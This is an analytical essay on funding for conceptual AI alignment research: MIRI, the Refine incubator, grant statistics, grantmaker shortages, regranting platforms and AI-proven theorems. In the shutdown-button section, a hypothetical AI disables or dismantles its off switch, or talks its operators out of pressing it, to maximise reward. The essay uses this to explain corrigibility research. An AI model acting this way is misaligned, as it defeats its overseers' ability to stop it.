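In 2024 MIRI made public communication and policy its top priority. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the institute had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development. The agent foundations team left at the end of June. MIRI could have afforded to keep the team for a while, since at the end of the year it still had about two years of reserves, and another $5.6 million of the anonymous gift was due to become available in 2025.

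Although MIRI had money in 2024 and no research it wanted to expand, money became a problem right away for the researchers. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024), Abram Demski, a well-known theorist, wrote that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and hadn't yet secured funding. He had spent much of his research time that year on the discussions that led to the team's closure, and then on applying for grants and jobs. A donor who paid his salary that summer would have bought conceptual research immediately, from someone who had been doing it for years.

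MIRI had also let go a small research team led by Vivek Hebbar. Someone asked why, and why MIRI didn't give talented young researchers stipends and mentoring for one to three years. Benson-Tilsen, who wasn't speaking for MIRI, guessed that it saw hope in almost no existing research and didn't expect this to change soon. If he was right, MIRI would have let the team go even with a larger budget or more applicants of the usual kind.

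### Refine: five people for three months

MIRI mostly hired people to work with its existing researchers, but Adam Shimi wanted to produce independent ones. In 2022, Shimi ran an incubator called Refine at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, with a grant from the LTFF. Refine was meant to create conceptual researchers comparable to Paul Christiano, John Wentworth or Vanessa Kosoy, with radically different agendas of their own.

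Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) explains the design of Refine. Shimi thought that newcomers who learn from an established researcher also absorb that researcher's assumptions, which makes it hard to see the problem in a new way. Newcomers who work alone get hardly any feedback. Refine therefore had a generalist mentor, Shimi, who was supposed to find the strengths and flaws in almost any approach without pushing one. This also saved the time of established conceptual researchers, who were scarce.

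Shimi selected participants first for resourcefulness, then for access to unusual ideas, then for understanding of alignment. He didn't require advanced mathematics or a background in machine learning. The five he chose received a stipend, travel and housing from August to October. They spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how to think about alignment, then ten weeks proposing ideas and discussing their flaws. They either developed each idea or wrote it up and moved on. Five established researchers, including Kosoy and Wentworth, had agreed to look at some of the results.

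In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), Shimi scored the programme at zero out of five. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from existing approaches. One was still working out an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one felt unready to work on alignment directly. Together they had published about 25 posts. All five said they would highly recommend Refine and had found it more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

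Shimi blamed the execution. He had advertised on websites and chat groups connected with effective altruism and the rationality community, so the applicants were quite similar, and he was unlikely to get a linguist or a sociologist. Each participant was somewhat weak in at least one trait that independent work requires, such as generating ideas or coping with the strain of working alone. Shimi also thought he should have started with a broad overview of existing research and exercises in finding its flaws.

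He had come to doubt the goal as well. Training people to find new directions leaves the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to the next generation. That might make sense if there is plenty of time, but Shimi had his own ideas and preferred to work on them. He planned no second cohort, partly for this reason and partly because MATS was already training conceptual researchers.

Refine's five participants are too few to tell us much. If one person in ten would succeed in a programme like this, there is a 59% chance that all five fail (0.9⁵). If three in ten would succeed, the chance is still 17%. Refine's result is therefore strong evidence only against the idea that most people chosen this way can produce a new agenda in three months, which few people believed. A reader commenting on *What I Learned Running Refine* asked whether MATS or any similar programme had statistics on how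 many conceptual researchers it produced. Shimi knew of none, so there was nothing to compare Refine with.

Shimi also made the assessment in November 2022, a few weeks after the programme ended, which was too early to reflect what the participants did later. One of the five, Tamsin Leake, went on to found Orthogonal, one of the three organisations on McAleese's list under agent foundations. That doesn't mean Orthogonal's research is good or that Refine caused its founding.

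Refine was also cheap. The retrospective doesn't give its cost, but five people for three months at the LTFF's usual stipend would come to $125,000, plus travel, housing and Shimi's time. A funder could have repeated it several times, with changes, for less than MIRI spent in four months of 2020.

### The lever that grantmakers had already pulled

From about 2021 to 2023, the LTFF and probably the FTX Future Fund gave many people short grants to learn about AI safety or move into it. Some of these people wanted to do conceptual work. After a forum participant urged grantmakers to give money freely to talented young people who couldn't yet prove their ability, two researchers argued there about what the results of the earlier grants meant.

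The first researcher, who had benefited from such grants, disagreed with the proposal. He compared grantmaking to a bandit problem, in which a gambler must choose which slot machines to keep playing without knowing their odds. Grantmakers had pulled this lever "a bunch of times", and it had not yet produced field-changing research. They had known the odds were low, so this was only a small reason to think worse of the grants. But they couldn't try everything, and more people were now applying in bad faith. He would have raised the bar for newcomers without ending the grants.

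When the other researcher asked which grants he meant, he said mainly the LTFF's grants for training and career changes. He had no statistics but assumed there had been many of these grants because he had met many recipients. Many people in his own MATS cohort had also received grants to continue their research, and relatively little seemed to have come of those.

The second researcher thought most of these grants fell far short of a proper attempt, so their results said much less about whether the idea could work. When pressed on what a proper attempt would look like, this researcher proposed that funders should:

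- value a good criticism as highly as a constructive idea, because ruling out half of the possibilities can be worth more than guessing at one of them;
- accept people for the way their thinking develops, as judged over at least a year of occasional mentoring, and care less about whether they have an agenda;
- commit to at least two years at the start, require less output, and continue the funding if the person's thinking is developing well;
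- offer a way to stay funded afterwards for people working outside the usual approaches;
- rely more on experienced alignment researchers and less on grantmakers to judge people;
- ask explicitly for work outside the usual approaches;
- do more to connect people with each other.

The second researcher admitted knowing little about funders' private processes, but suspected that some of this was already happening in places, though not enough and not all together. The researcher also thought alignment was so hard that most of the money would do more good if spent on delaying advanced AI or making people smarter.

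The first researcher agreed that this would be a great programme, but said it was a different approach from the one he had been talking about. He still worried that newcomers would waste effort on new ideas without understanding the old ones, but was convinced by the answer that experienced researchers would choose the newcomers. By the end they agreed on most things, including that the old grants had achieved little and that nobody had tried the new kind on any scale.

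However, the proposed two years at $100,000 a year would cost $200,000, over five times the LTFF's average grant of about $37,500. Longer grants would therefore have to succeed more than five times as often to produce as many good researchers per dollar, before counting the mentors' time. At $100,000 a year, $37,500 lasts four and a half months, and hardly anyone can learn agent foundations and produce something new in that time. If the chance of success over such a short period is close to zero, longer grants could meet that requirement even with a low success rate.

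### A small Bayesian calculation

The first researcher called the poor results a small update, and an example with invented numbers shows roughly how small. A grant succeeds if specialists would eventually consider the recipient clearly worth funding. Suppose newcomer grants for conceptual work succeed either 5% of the time (G), which would make them a good investment, or 1% of the time (B), which would not. Suppose also that a funder initially considers G and B equally likely.

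Now suppose the funder makes n grants and sees no successes. Many successes would not be visible yet, because the research takes years, and some would go unnoticed because specialists disagree about what is good. If a share v of successes is visible by now, the chance of seeing none is (1 − 0.05v)ⁿ under G and (1 − 0.01v)ⁿ under B. With equal starting odds, Bayes' theorem gives

P(G | no visible successes) = (1 − 0.05v)ⁿ / [(1 − 0.05v)ⁿ + (1 − 0.01v)ⁿ]

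With 30 grants and 30% of successes visible, a funder has a 64% chance of seeing no successes if the grants are a good investment and a 91% chance if they aren't. Seeing none should lower the funder's confidence that the grants are a good investment from 50% to 41%.

| Grants | Successes visible by now | Confidence that the grants are good, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 47% |
| 30 | 30% | 41% |
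| 30 | All | 22% |
| 200 | 30% | 8% |

The conclusion depends heavily on how many grants there were. The LTFF paid 327 grants of all kinds between January 2022 and April 2023. If about a tenth went to newcomers trying conceptual work, which is only a guess, there were around 30, costing a little over $1 million. Other funders' grants and later ones would raise the total. If the total is closer to 200, the record is much worse. Even the Alignment Project, with perhaps 30 theoretical projects among its 60, is a small test by this standard.

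Whether successes are visible yet matters nearly as much. The participant who had asked grantmakers to give more freely wouldn't expect a grant to an 18-year-old to produce results in less than four years. By that estimate, grants from 2022 would only now be starting to show results. If success means "field-changing research", which is a very high bar, the rates might be 0.5% and 0.1%. Thirty grants with no success would then lower the funder's confidence only to 47%, even if every success were visible at once.

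The old grants are even weaker evidence about two-year grants. Suppose short grants have an even chance of being a good investment if two-year grants are, and no chance if two-year grants are not. Then 30 disappointing short grants lower the funder's confidence that two-year grants are a good investment from 50% to only 46%.

People who start with different views will also continue to disagree, since the grants would give neither side much reason to change its mind. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that money can't buy this kind of research might start at 10%, and the same 30 grants would lower that to 7%.

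In the illustration, the expected success rate falls from 3% to about 2.6%, so at $37,500 a grant, the expected cost of one good researcher rises from $1.25 million to about $1.4 million. When considering the next application, a funder should still support a newcomer who was well above the bar, but one who was just above it would now be just below.

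## The shortage of people who can judge proposals, and limits set by donors

A funder with money and good applicants can still make few grants if it has too few people who can tell which applicants are good. Coefficient Giving says it is very short of such people. Most of the evidence covers AI safety as a whole, but one grantmaker's account is partly about theory. Critics also say that Coefficient Giving's main donor cared too much about reputation to support many of the field's founders. By 2026, that criticism looked less true of conceptual researchers than in 2024.

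### Three people and $140 million

In late 2025, Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team had three people investigating grants and expected to give away over $140 million that year, or about $47 million per investigator. Its 2026 job advertisement, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, predicted that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. Coefficient Giving had extended the application deadline because too few people applied, and it often hired fewer people in a round than it had planned.

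When the team offered Jake Mendel a job in 2024, he was the only candidate left, and it would have hired nobody if he had refused. A year later, Mendel wrote that the team wanted three or four more people and might not find them. It looks for people who could succeed as researchers, and most of them would rather do research. Hiring people to judge conceptual work also leaves fewer people to do it, whatever they are paid. If a funder hired an agent foundations researcher to assess proposals, that field would lose one of its roughly thirteen researchers.

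Mendel reports that grants grew in step with the team, and that each dollar did about as much good as before. We would expect this if staff had been the limit. However, a funder that decides to give away more money will also hire people to do it, so the bigger budget may have caused some of the hiring.

The shortage of grantmakers depends on how high the hiring bar is, just as the shortage of applicants depends on the funding bar. Mendel expected the team to lower its bar slightly but thought lowering it a lot would do diffuse, long-term harm, though he acknowledged that this might be the wrong trade-off. One frustrated commenter under the 2026 advertisement found it hard to believe that each job attracted fewer than ten qualified people. The commenter gave no figures, and Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have published how many candidates narrowly miss its bar.

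Grantmakers short of staff time are most likely to neglect small grants. Suppose a grantmaker needs 100 hours to assess a $5 million grant to an organisation and 20 hours to assess a $100,000 grant to a theorist whose work is worth twice as much per dollar. The larger grant does 25 times as much good but takes five times as long to assess, so each hour spent on it does five times as much good. A funder short of money should fund the theorist first, but a funder short of staff should start with the organisation and may never get to the theorist.

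A commenter on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* wrote in 2023 that an established organisation might find it easier to get $1 million from Open Philanthropy than an individual would to get $10,000 from the LTFF. The commenter reasoned that the two grants probably took about the same amount of administrative work and that the organisation was easier to trust.

### When a funder hires a theorist

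Mendel told readers that if his team wasn't funding something they wanted funded, there was a good chance it hadn't had time to think about it or lacked the expertise to tell good proposals from bad. Mendel himself had spent most of his time on mathematical theory before he became a grantmaker.

The colleague who credited Mendel with more and better grants in interpretability and theory said that his contributions to those parts of the 2025 call for proposals attracted better applications than the colleague's own version would have. The colleague also credited him with giving applicants useful suggestions and starting projects that the colleague wouldn't have thought of. Because Mendel could assess proposals faster and was more comfortable defending them, the team funded a wider range of work.

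This is close to direct evidence that the funder had lacked someone who could judge theory proposals. The colleague compared Mendel's grants with those the same funder would have made without him, while most evidence in this dispute compares different funders or different years. But Mendel's post was a recruiting advertisement, and the colleague was adding to it. Neither counted the theory grants made before and after Mendel joined. The theory work was also probably mostly about trained neural networks.

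The 2025 call fits this reading, since it favoured subjects its evaluators knew and left out agent foundations. Agent foundations may have lacked a specialist in 2025, as neural network theory did before Mendel arrived. The colleague suspected that the team was neglecting other areas as large as interpretability and theory, each needing someone to take charge of it. Coefficient Giving could test this for agent foundations by hiring one specialist for a year or two and counting the good proposals that person found.

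### "I can name right now five organizations"

The blogger Scott Alexander didn't see why a shortage of grantmakers should hold up funding. He sometimes helps the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose grants, and he was the commenter who named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. He pointed out that the Fund hires people for a month or two, and they move millions of dollars to organisations that seem good and underfunded. He argued that if this works, grantmaking is easy and Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, but if grantmaking is hard, the Fund is probably doing harm and should stop.

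The advertisement's author answered partly by citing the funding bar, the queue for staff time and some organisations' wish for money from other donors, which was scarcer. Some organisations that had recently received a grant also now had room for more, but staff couldn't check every grantee every few months. Coefficient Giving was already happy to fund many of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's choices generously, though in some cases it knew something that made it more pessimistic.

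The author also expected the new staff to spend most of their time looking for gaps in the field, outlining an organisation to fill each one, and searching for a founder. This takes far longer than answering applications. So Alexander could be right that giving more to known organisations is easy, and Coefficient Giving could be right that it needs more people to create new ones. But that need wouldn't explain why the easy grants have to wait, except where they fall below the funding bar.

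Alexander's objection is weaker for conceptual research because there are so few organisations to give to. The three agent foundations groups on McAleese's list have eight people in total, who would cost $1.6 million a year at $200,000 each, including overheads. Once those groups are funded, a funder has to choose among individuals and small new projects, which takes more judgment per dollar. Some of those choices don't look very hard, though. AFFINE's organisers were asking for the minimum wage while they prepared a second seminar, and a part-time grantmaker who knew the field could probably have decided on that request in a day.

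Alexander's own grants programme, which covers many subjects besides AI, received 654 applications in 2025 and funded 42. In *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), he told the other applicants that many of them had great ideas, but that the programme couldn't evaluate some ideas deeply enough to feel comfortable supporting them, and turned down others because of a conflict of interest or a lack of money.

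Evaluators for the Survival and Flourishing Fund were also overworked. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has helped choose its grants four times, wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that evaluators in the 2026 round were supposed to spend 30 hours on more than 200 applications, or about nine minutes each. He spent longer, in some past rounds several times as long, and still felt short of time. But he would also gladly have directed far more money than the round had available, so giving the evaluators more money would have led to more grants despite their workload.

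Another commenter under the advertisement doubted that AI safety needed more grantmakers. The commenter estimated that the field had about 1,400 full-time workers and 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers for each grantmaker. At about ten people per organisation, each grantmaker would have fewer than three organisations to look after, and many of the 1,400 worked for companies or governments and needed no grants. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that it made more sense to count everyone who could work on AI safety if funded, because finding those people was a large part of the job. The commenter wasn't convinced, since by some accounts that would include nearly everybody. However many grantmakers there are, they are little help to a theorist if none of them can follow the theorist's argument.

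### Could the field's founders still get money?

In 2024 Oliver Habryka wrote that he couldn't think of anyone he would credit with creating or shaping AI safety who could still get money from Open Philanthropy. The people he credited included Yudkowsky, Garrabrant and Demski. He also said he would be very surprised if Wentworth's research could get funding. He thought MIRI couldn't get funding either, although Open Philanthropy had given it $14.6 million between 2016 and 2020.

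Habryka blamed the donor more than the staff. Nearly all of Open Philanthropy's money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025) summarises Habryka's view that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this severely restricted what Open Philanthropy could do. Good Ventures announced in 2024 that it was leaving a few areas, which made up less than 5% of its yearly grants, but Habryka thought the real restrictions went further. In his view, an organisation might lose all its funding for doing any work in an excluded area, such as the possible sentience of AI systems, and people who seemed likely to say something embarrassing would find it hard to get grants.

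Habryka relied largely on private conversations and described part of his account as speculation. One researcher called the claim about founders obviously false, because many early AI safety researchers, including Rohin Shah and Geoffrey Irving, now worked for companies or governments and didn't need grants. They did have those jobs, but that doesn't show that they could have got grants. Habryka later clarified that he meant money for the work these people considered most important. He also conceded that Paul Christiano could very likely get funding and had been avoiding it because of conflicts of interest. It was odd that the list included Joe Carlsmith, since he worked at Open Philanthropy.

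A third participant said the absence of a particular group of theorists might not mean much, because Open Philanthropy had only two technical AI safety grantmakers and didn't fund many technical projects of any kind. Habryka replied that it was still by far the largest funder in the field. In 2023 a FAR staff member had said that most people's funding came directly or indirectly from Open Philanthropy. Estimates in the same discussion of its share of the LTFF's money ranged from 40% to two-thirds.

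Hiring people who could judge theory would have led to more theory grants if Open Philanthropy lacked such people, but it would have made no difference to anyone the donor wouldn't support.

Events since then suggest that a lack of expertise was the bigger obstacle for conceptual research, at least recently. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution now supports both Garrabrant and Demski, so the funder has no lasting objection to agent foundations or to paying these two people through an organisation. But it may have been unwilling to give either of them an individual grant in 2024, when Demski was looking for one.

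A critic who had three calls with Coefficient Giving reached a similar conclusion in a late 2025 comment on Mendel's post. The critic wrote that the organisation could fund work that people with a strong technical understanding of alignment thought might help, but mostly didn't because most of its grantmakers lacked that understanding, though Mendel and some others had a fair part of it.

Moskovitz also seems willing to try a less restricted arrangement. In the summer of 2026 Habryka launched a funding platform, which he described in *Lightcone Commons* (2026). He expected donors to give $15–25 million in the first round, including about $5 million from Moskovitz, though donors could still change their minds. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares were among the people who had agreed to evaluate applications. Nobody on the platform can veto another donor's grant, but donors choose which evaluators to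 follow, so Moskovitz's money won't necessarily go where Yudkowsky recommends.

Other funds also have restrictions. Habryka told Austin Chen, who runs an incubator for software projects, that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had suddenly stopped making its fast grants to advocacy organisations. About 25 organisations had expected the money, and Habryka guessed that the change had delayed $3 million to $10 million. This didn't affect theorists directly, but it shows the risk of depending on one fund.

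### Giving theorists a budget

Coefficient Giving could learn more about conceptual work by talking to the people who do it. The critic under Mendel's post thought these conversations often went badly because most people talking to grantmakers were asking for money. Conceptual researchers also often failed to describe experimental work in terms its supporters would accept, so grantmakers had less reason to trust their views on theory. The critic suggested about ten possible grantmakers to the organisation, many of whom wanted to keep doing research but were interested in regranting alongside it.

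Habryka prefers part-time grantmakers for a different reason. He told Chen that he doesn't think grantmaking benefits from specialisation, because full-time grantmakers lose touch with the work they judge. He thinks Coefficient Giving did better when many of its grantmakers also did research and published their ideas.

For example, an anonymous regrantor on Habryka's platform wrote in a 2026 post, *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence*, that they want to fund technical work ambitious enough that it might apply to systems far more capable than people, such as Orthogonal, Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, Wentworth's research and some of the work at Resolution. The regrantor is mostly not interested in evaluations, interpretability, or machine learning theory that has no clear route to aligning superintelligence. A large funder would usually find most of its technical projects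 in these areas.

Unusually, the regrantor also prefers people they have seen doing good work to people who write good applications. They are willing to pay very capable people who need time to develop a plan. They usually talk to applicants before funding them, and often help with the project afterwards. Most grants will be under $50,000. At the LTFF's usual rate, $40,000 would support a theorist for nearly five months, so $1 million could fund 25 such grants, or ten people for a year.

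A regrantor like this saves time because they already know the field, but knowing the field also creates conflicts of interest. The regrantor doesn't worry about funding friends or past collaborators, but won't fund partners or possible romantic interests. In a field with a few dozen people, a rule against funding acquaintances would exclude many of the best applicants. Without such a rule, someone outside the regrantor's circle may have little chance. The regrantor will reveal their identity only to serious donors, so other people can't check their record.

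This regrantor's strong opinions could also be wrong. If interpretability turns out to be the best route to a theory of how AI systems form goals, they will have missed it. A donor can reduce the risk by giving budgets to several people who disagree. Ten regrantors with $500,000 each would cost $5 million, the amount Moskovitz tentatively put into the platform's first round.

Habryka's platform lets donors give budgets to regrantors, who can spend the money immediately. Suppose a theorist runs out of money in November and the next round of grants is in January. A regrantor can send $10,000 at once. If the round then awards the theorist $60,000, the first $10,000 goes back into the regrantor's budget and the theorist receives the other $50,000. If the round awards nothing, the regrantor usually doesn't get the $10,000 back. This would help people who live from one small grant to the next,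 provided that some of the regrantors understand their work.

The platform's fees may pull the other way. Evaluators normally receive 2% of the money that donors give on their recommendation, which is $1,000 for a $50,000 grant and $100,000 for a $5 million one. The fee pays for their time, but it also gives them a reason to look at large organisations first. (The anonymous regrantor plans to pass the fee on to grantees, at least in the first round.)

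### When another funder has already said no

A regrantor who looks for neglected projects will often see proposals that other funders have rejected. Some of those funders may have noticed a flaw that the regrantor missed. The regrantor therefore faces adverse selection, because the proposals that are still unfunded are worse on average than the original pool.

*My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* doesn't treat the problem as important. In its author's experience, many of the best cheap opportunities go unfunded while large sums go to prestigious projects that are easy to assess. A commenter answered that a regrantor who ignores other funders will, on average, make worse grants than they expect. But deferring to other funders too much counts the same evidence more than once and gives their mistakes too much influence. The commenter thought regrantors have to work out how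 much to defer.

A made-up case shows how large the difference can be. Suppose half of the proposals a regrantor reads are good, and the regrantor likes 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. A large funder, judging independently, rejects 40% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones. The regrantor now likes a proposal that the large funder has rejected, and a smaller funder has rejected it only because the large one did.

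| How the regrantor treats the rejections | Estimated chance that the proposal is good |
|---|---|
| Ignores both | 73% |
| Counts the large funder's judgment once | 57% |
| Counts two independent judgments | 40% |

The correct probability is 57%. A regrantor who funds anything with at least an even chance of being good should accept this proposal, but would reject it if they counted the rejection twice. A regrantor who ignores rejections would correctly accept it, but with too much confidence, and would sometimes fund a proposal that a better-informed person would refuse.

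Now suppose the large funder can't judge conceptual work and rejects 90% of it, good or bad. Its rejection is then no evidence about quality, and 73% is correct. The same is true if a proposal was rejected because nobody had time to read it or because the donor found it embarrassing. A rejection based on private information about the applicant should count for much more, and the LTFF's managers sometimes had such information.

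Regrantors would benefit from knowing why a proposal failed. One commenter on the advertisement suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which organisations it considered below its bar and which were still waiting for its staff to assess them. Habryka's platform encourages evaluators to share their assessments with each other, though they can keep sensitive ones private. But if many evaluators read the same assessment before forming their own views, their agreement will be weaker evidence than it looks.

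### Could more money bury the good research?

Some people would deal with the shortage of judges by vetting proposals less carefully. But Wentworth said in 2023 that no money at all would be better than a flood of government money, which he expected to fill the field with useless projects.

Wentworth argued that the ideas that spread through a field are those its typical researchers find convincing, regardless of what its best researchers think. The best psychologists may have known enough statistics to recognise a bad study, but the typical psychologist didn't, so the field accepted many famous results that later failed to replicate. In Wentworth's view, cancer research survived a large influx of money because clinical trials eventually show whether a treatment works. Alignment has no such test for its most important problems.

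Part of Wentworth's objection was that public money would speed up the development of more capable AI. Apart from that, Wentworth was unsure whether a large amount of badly directed money would do good or harm, but was fairly confident it would achieve less than a tenth of what one would expect from its size.

Another participant disagreed with almost all of this. In their experience, private grantmakers in AI safety already decided mostly on superficial grounds, so giving money out more evenly might not be much worse. They added that universities support plenty of specialised research that no politician understands. They thought the simplest assumption was that more secure posts would lead to more people working on the problem and more results.

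The same participant's main example was French mathematics. France had won 13 Fields Medals, the best-known prize in mathematics, while the far larger and richer United States had won 15. The participant attributed France's record to its many secure, publicly funded posts, and thought Wentworth's research was much closer to pure mathematics than to cancer research. In a later debate about this example, someone pointed to Laurent Lafforgue, who reportedly published almost nothing for about seven years after his doctorate, before the work that won him the medal. A theorist on one-year grants would have had to find a new funder several times in that period.

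But the comparison with French mathematics has problems. French students who are good at science often spend two years on intensive mathematics before the exams for the elite schools, and this may matter as much as job security. France also has secure posts in other sciences but is not nearly as dominant in them. The most serious problem is that mathematicians can judge each other's work by checking proofs, which is not enough in alignment. As someone replied to the original argument, an alignment paper can contain valid mathematics that has nothing to do with real AI systems.

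Weak work does more harm when it makes good work harder to find. Suppose a field has 40 researchers, half of whom do good work, and new money expands it to 400, of whom 40 do good work. The amount of good research has doubled, but a student who picks a supervisor at random now has a one in ten chance of finding a good one, down from one in two. The expansion was worthwhile if students and funders can tell good work from weak, but if they can't, the next generation of researchers may be worse than the last.

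The Alignment Project is a small test of public funding in which specialists, not politicians, judged the research. UK AISI awarded at most £27 million, a tiny fraction of the $100 billion a year that Wentworth was asked about. The project's results will provide some evidence about whether a government can choose alignment projects well, but very little about what would happen if it spent thousands of times as much.

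Secure posts would at least require fewer funding decisions. A funder that supports ten theorists with one-year grants makes 100 decisions in a decade, but only ten if it gives them ten-year posts. It could then have several specialists spend weeks on each candidate, which is roughly what MATS's interviewees thought it took to identify people who could start new lines of research. But each mistake would cost $1 million instead of $100,000 at the LTFF's usual rate. A review after two years would limit the loss to $200,000 for people who clearly weren't suited to the work, though the funder would need someone able to recognise them.

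## How AI that does mathematics changes the question

Most of the arguments about money and researchers date from a time when only people could do theory. In 2026, AI systems began to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, sometimes for a few thousand dollars of computing. Money could largely replace the missing theorists if conceptual alignment research were mostly proving theorems. But researchers also have to choose definitions and decide whether those definitions fit the systems people worry about, and it is less clear how well AI can do that.

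### What AI systems proved

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released another later the same day. The problem concerns two numbers calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can find the determinant of a large grid quickly. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that no similarly quick method exists for the permanent. As Aaronson explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the new proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step.

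Earlier that month Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. This took about six weeks, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026). The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and people hadn't yet had time to understand it. Before these results, 25 Fields Medalists had already signed a declaration acknowledging that AI could solve major outstanding problems in many fields, which Tao (2026) posted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

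AI is also supplying ideas. Aaronson describes a new algorithm for connecting all the points in a network using the smallest total length of links, which settled a question that had been open for decades. The three computer scientists who published it wrote that AI had generated the main ideas and that they had checked and simplified the result.

Willison (2026) reports in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI spent less than $2,000 on each of ten results it announced in the summer, all on problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison notes that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If each attempt costs $2,000 and one in ten works, a result costs $20,000, a fifth of the LTFF's usual yearly stipend.

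However, people had stated all these problems precisely long before AI solved them. Conceptual alignment research has few problems like that.

### A theorem about a shutdown button

One problem in agent foundations is how to design a system that lets people switch it off. Suppose a system gets 10 points for finishing a task and 0 if its operators press a button that shuts it down. It estimates a 20% chance that they will press it. If it leaves the button alone, its expected score is 0.8 × 10 = 8. If it can disable the button and lose only 0.5 points, its expected score is 9.5, so it disables the button.

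An early proposal was to compensate the system for being shut down. Let p be the chance that the operators press the button after the system takes some action, N the value the system expects if they don't, and S the value it expects if they do. The designers add N − S to the system's score whenever someone presses the button. Its expected score is then

(1 − p)N + p(S + N − S) = N

The chance p no longer appears, so the system gains nothing by making a press more or less likely. In the example, leaving the button alone now scores 10 and disabling it scores 9.5, so the system leaves it alone. A current AI system could prove this theorem immediately.

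But suppose the button contains a part that would raise the task's value from 10 to 11. Taking the button apart scores 10.5, after the 0.5 penalty, and leaving it alone scores 10, so the system takes it apart. The theorem is still true, because the system does this to get the part and is indifferent to being shut down. But people wanted a system they could still switch off, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

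A researcher could add a requirement that the system keep the button working. The system might then maintain the button but persuade its operators not to press it. Forbidding everything that makes a press less likely would be too strict, because the system couldn't warn its operators that a sudden shutdown would injure someone. So the researcher needs a definition that separates informing people from manipulating them. Even with a good definition, someone would have to work out whether the theorem applies to real systems. A trained neural network contains no explicit list of how much it values each outcome, so its designers may have no way to calculate N − S.

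AI could help with much of this. If a researcher asked a current model how a system could satisfy the first definition and still be impossible to switch off, the model might well produce the spare-part example. But a proof checker can't show when the list of failures is complete.

Ordinary mathematics has a milder version of this problem. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) notes that people still have to confirm that the theorem written in Lean is the intended one, with no extra assumption or altered definition. This is fairly easy for the permanent because mathematicians agree on its definition, but they have no agreed definition of manipulation. *Agent foundations* points out that axioms and theorems can be mathematically valid without reflecting anything in reality, so validity alone isn't enough for a theorem meant to keep a real system safe.

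Definitions can be most of the achievement in pure mathematics too. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes one of his best theorems as shockingly easy to prove. The proof takes a few pages once the preliminaries are right, so the hard part was presumably thinking of them.

### Can AI choose the definitions as well?

AFFINE's organisers expect the research to remain limited by people. They wrote after their seminar that AI will keep improving fastest at well-specified problems with clear checks, and that it is very difficult to evaluate intellectual work you couldn't do yourself. So they think useful progress will require people who understand the alignment problem, even if the AI systems are trustworthy. They have a stake in this view because they run a programme to train such people.

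*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, March 2026) similarly concluded that AI could help brainstorm formal versions of a vague concern but couldn't replace human judgment about whether they captured the right concern. Africa thought this was unlikely to change within 18 months, or by September 2027.

Theorists who tried AI in the first half of 2026 had mixed experiences. In the forum discussion *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a researcher who works with David Lorell wrote that Lorell tried giving an AI model something to do about once a day. The models were good at finding known facts and sometimes combined a few into a technical proof, but were almost always useless for anything new. A later reply said newer models were better at what the old ones already did fairly well, but left open whether they could do new theory. Abram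 Demski was more positive, saying Claude 4.8 had passed a tipping point where he could keep making progress. These are a few people's impressions and seem to predate the autumn's results, so they are weak evidence about what the best models can do now.

The argument that AI can do more of the conceptual work relies partly on experiments in which AI chose its own approach. Anthropic had AI researchers propose training methods to reduce ten measurable alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The best of their methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the AI researchers human ideas to start from didn't improve their results. But the AI researchers could measure their success with benchmarks, which don't exist for a new definition of manipulation.

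*Automated Alignment Research, Abductively*, a 2026 post, describes an attempt to automate theory as well. Its author gave an AI research assistant called Liz Lemma one paper on auctioning sponsored questions and another on incomplete contracts and AI alignment, and mentioned an interest in chatbots whose incentives differ from their users'. About 30 minutes later, Liz Lemma returned four papers. The author thought people probably still needed to intervene, but that AI could plausibly reduce the number of unaddressed alignment questions.

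The four papers show that AI can choose a question and build a mathematical model around it, but not that it chose well. The review scores published with the papers are automated too. The assistant could also borrow definitions that economists had developed over decades, so the papers' work is closer to the Alignment Project's economic theory than to agent foundations.

A direct test wouldn't be very hard to run. Researchers could mix definitions proposed by AI and by people, hide who wrote each one, and ask specialists which they would build on. A year later, the researchers could check which ones the specialists had used. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for agent foundations.

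### What computing time can buy

Suppose AI can do a share f of a theorist's work at little cost, and a person has to do the rest. The theorist can then do 1/(1 − f) times as much research. The table applies this to the roughly thirteen people at agent foundations organisations.

| Share of the work AI does | Equivalent number of theorists without AI | Added by hiring one more theorist |
|---|---|---|
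| None | 13 | 1 |
| 20% | 16 | 1.25 |
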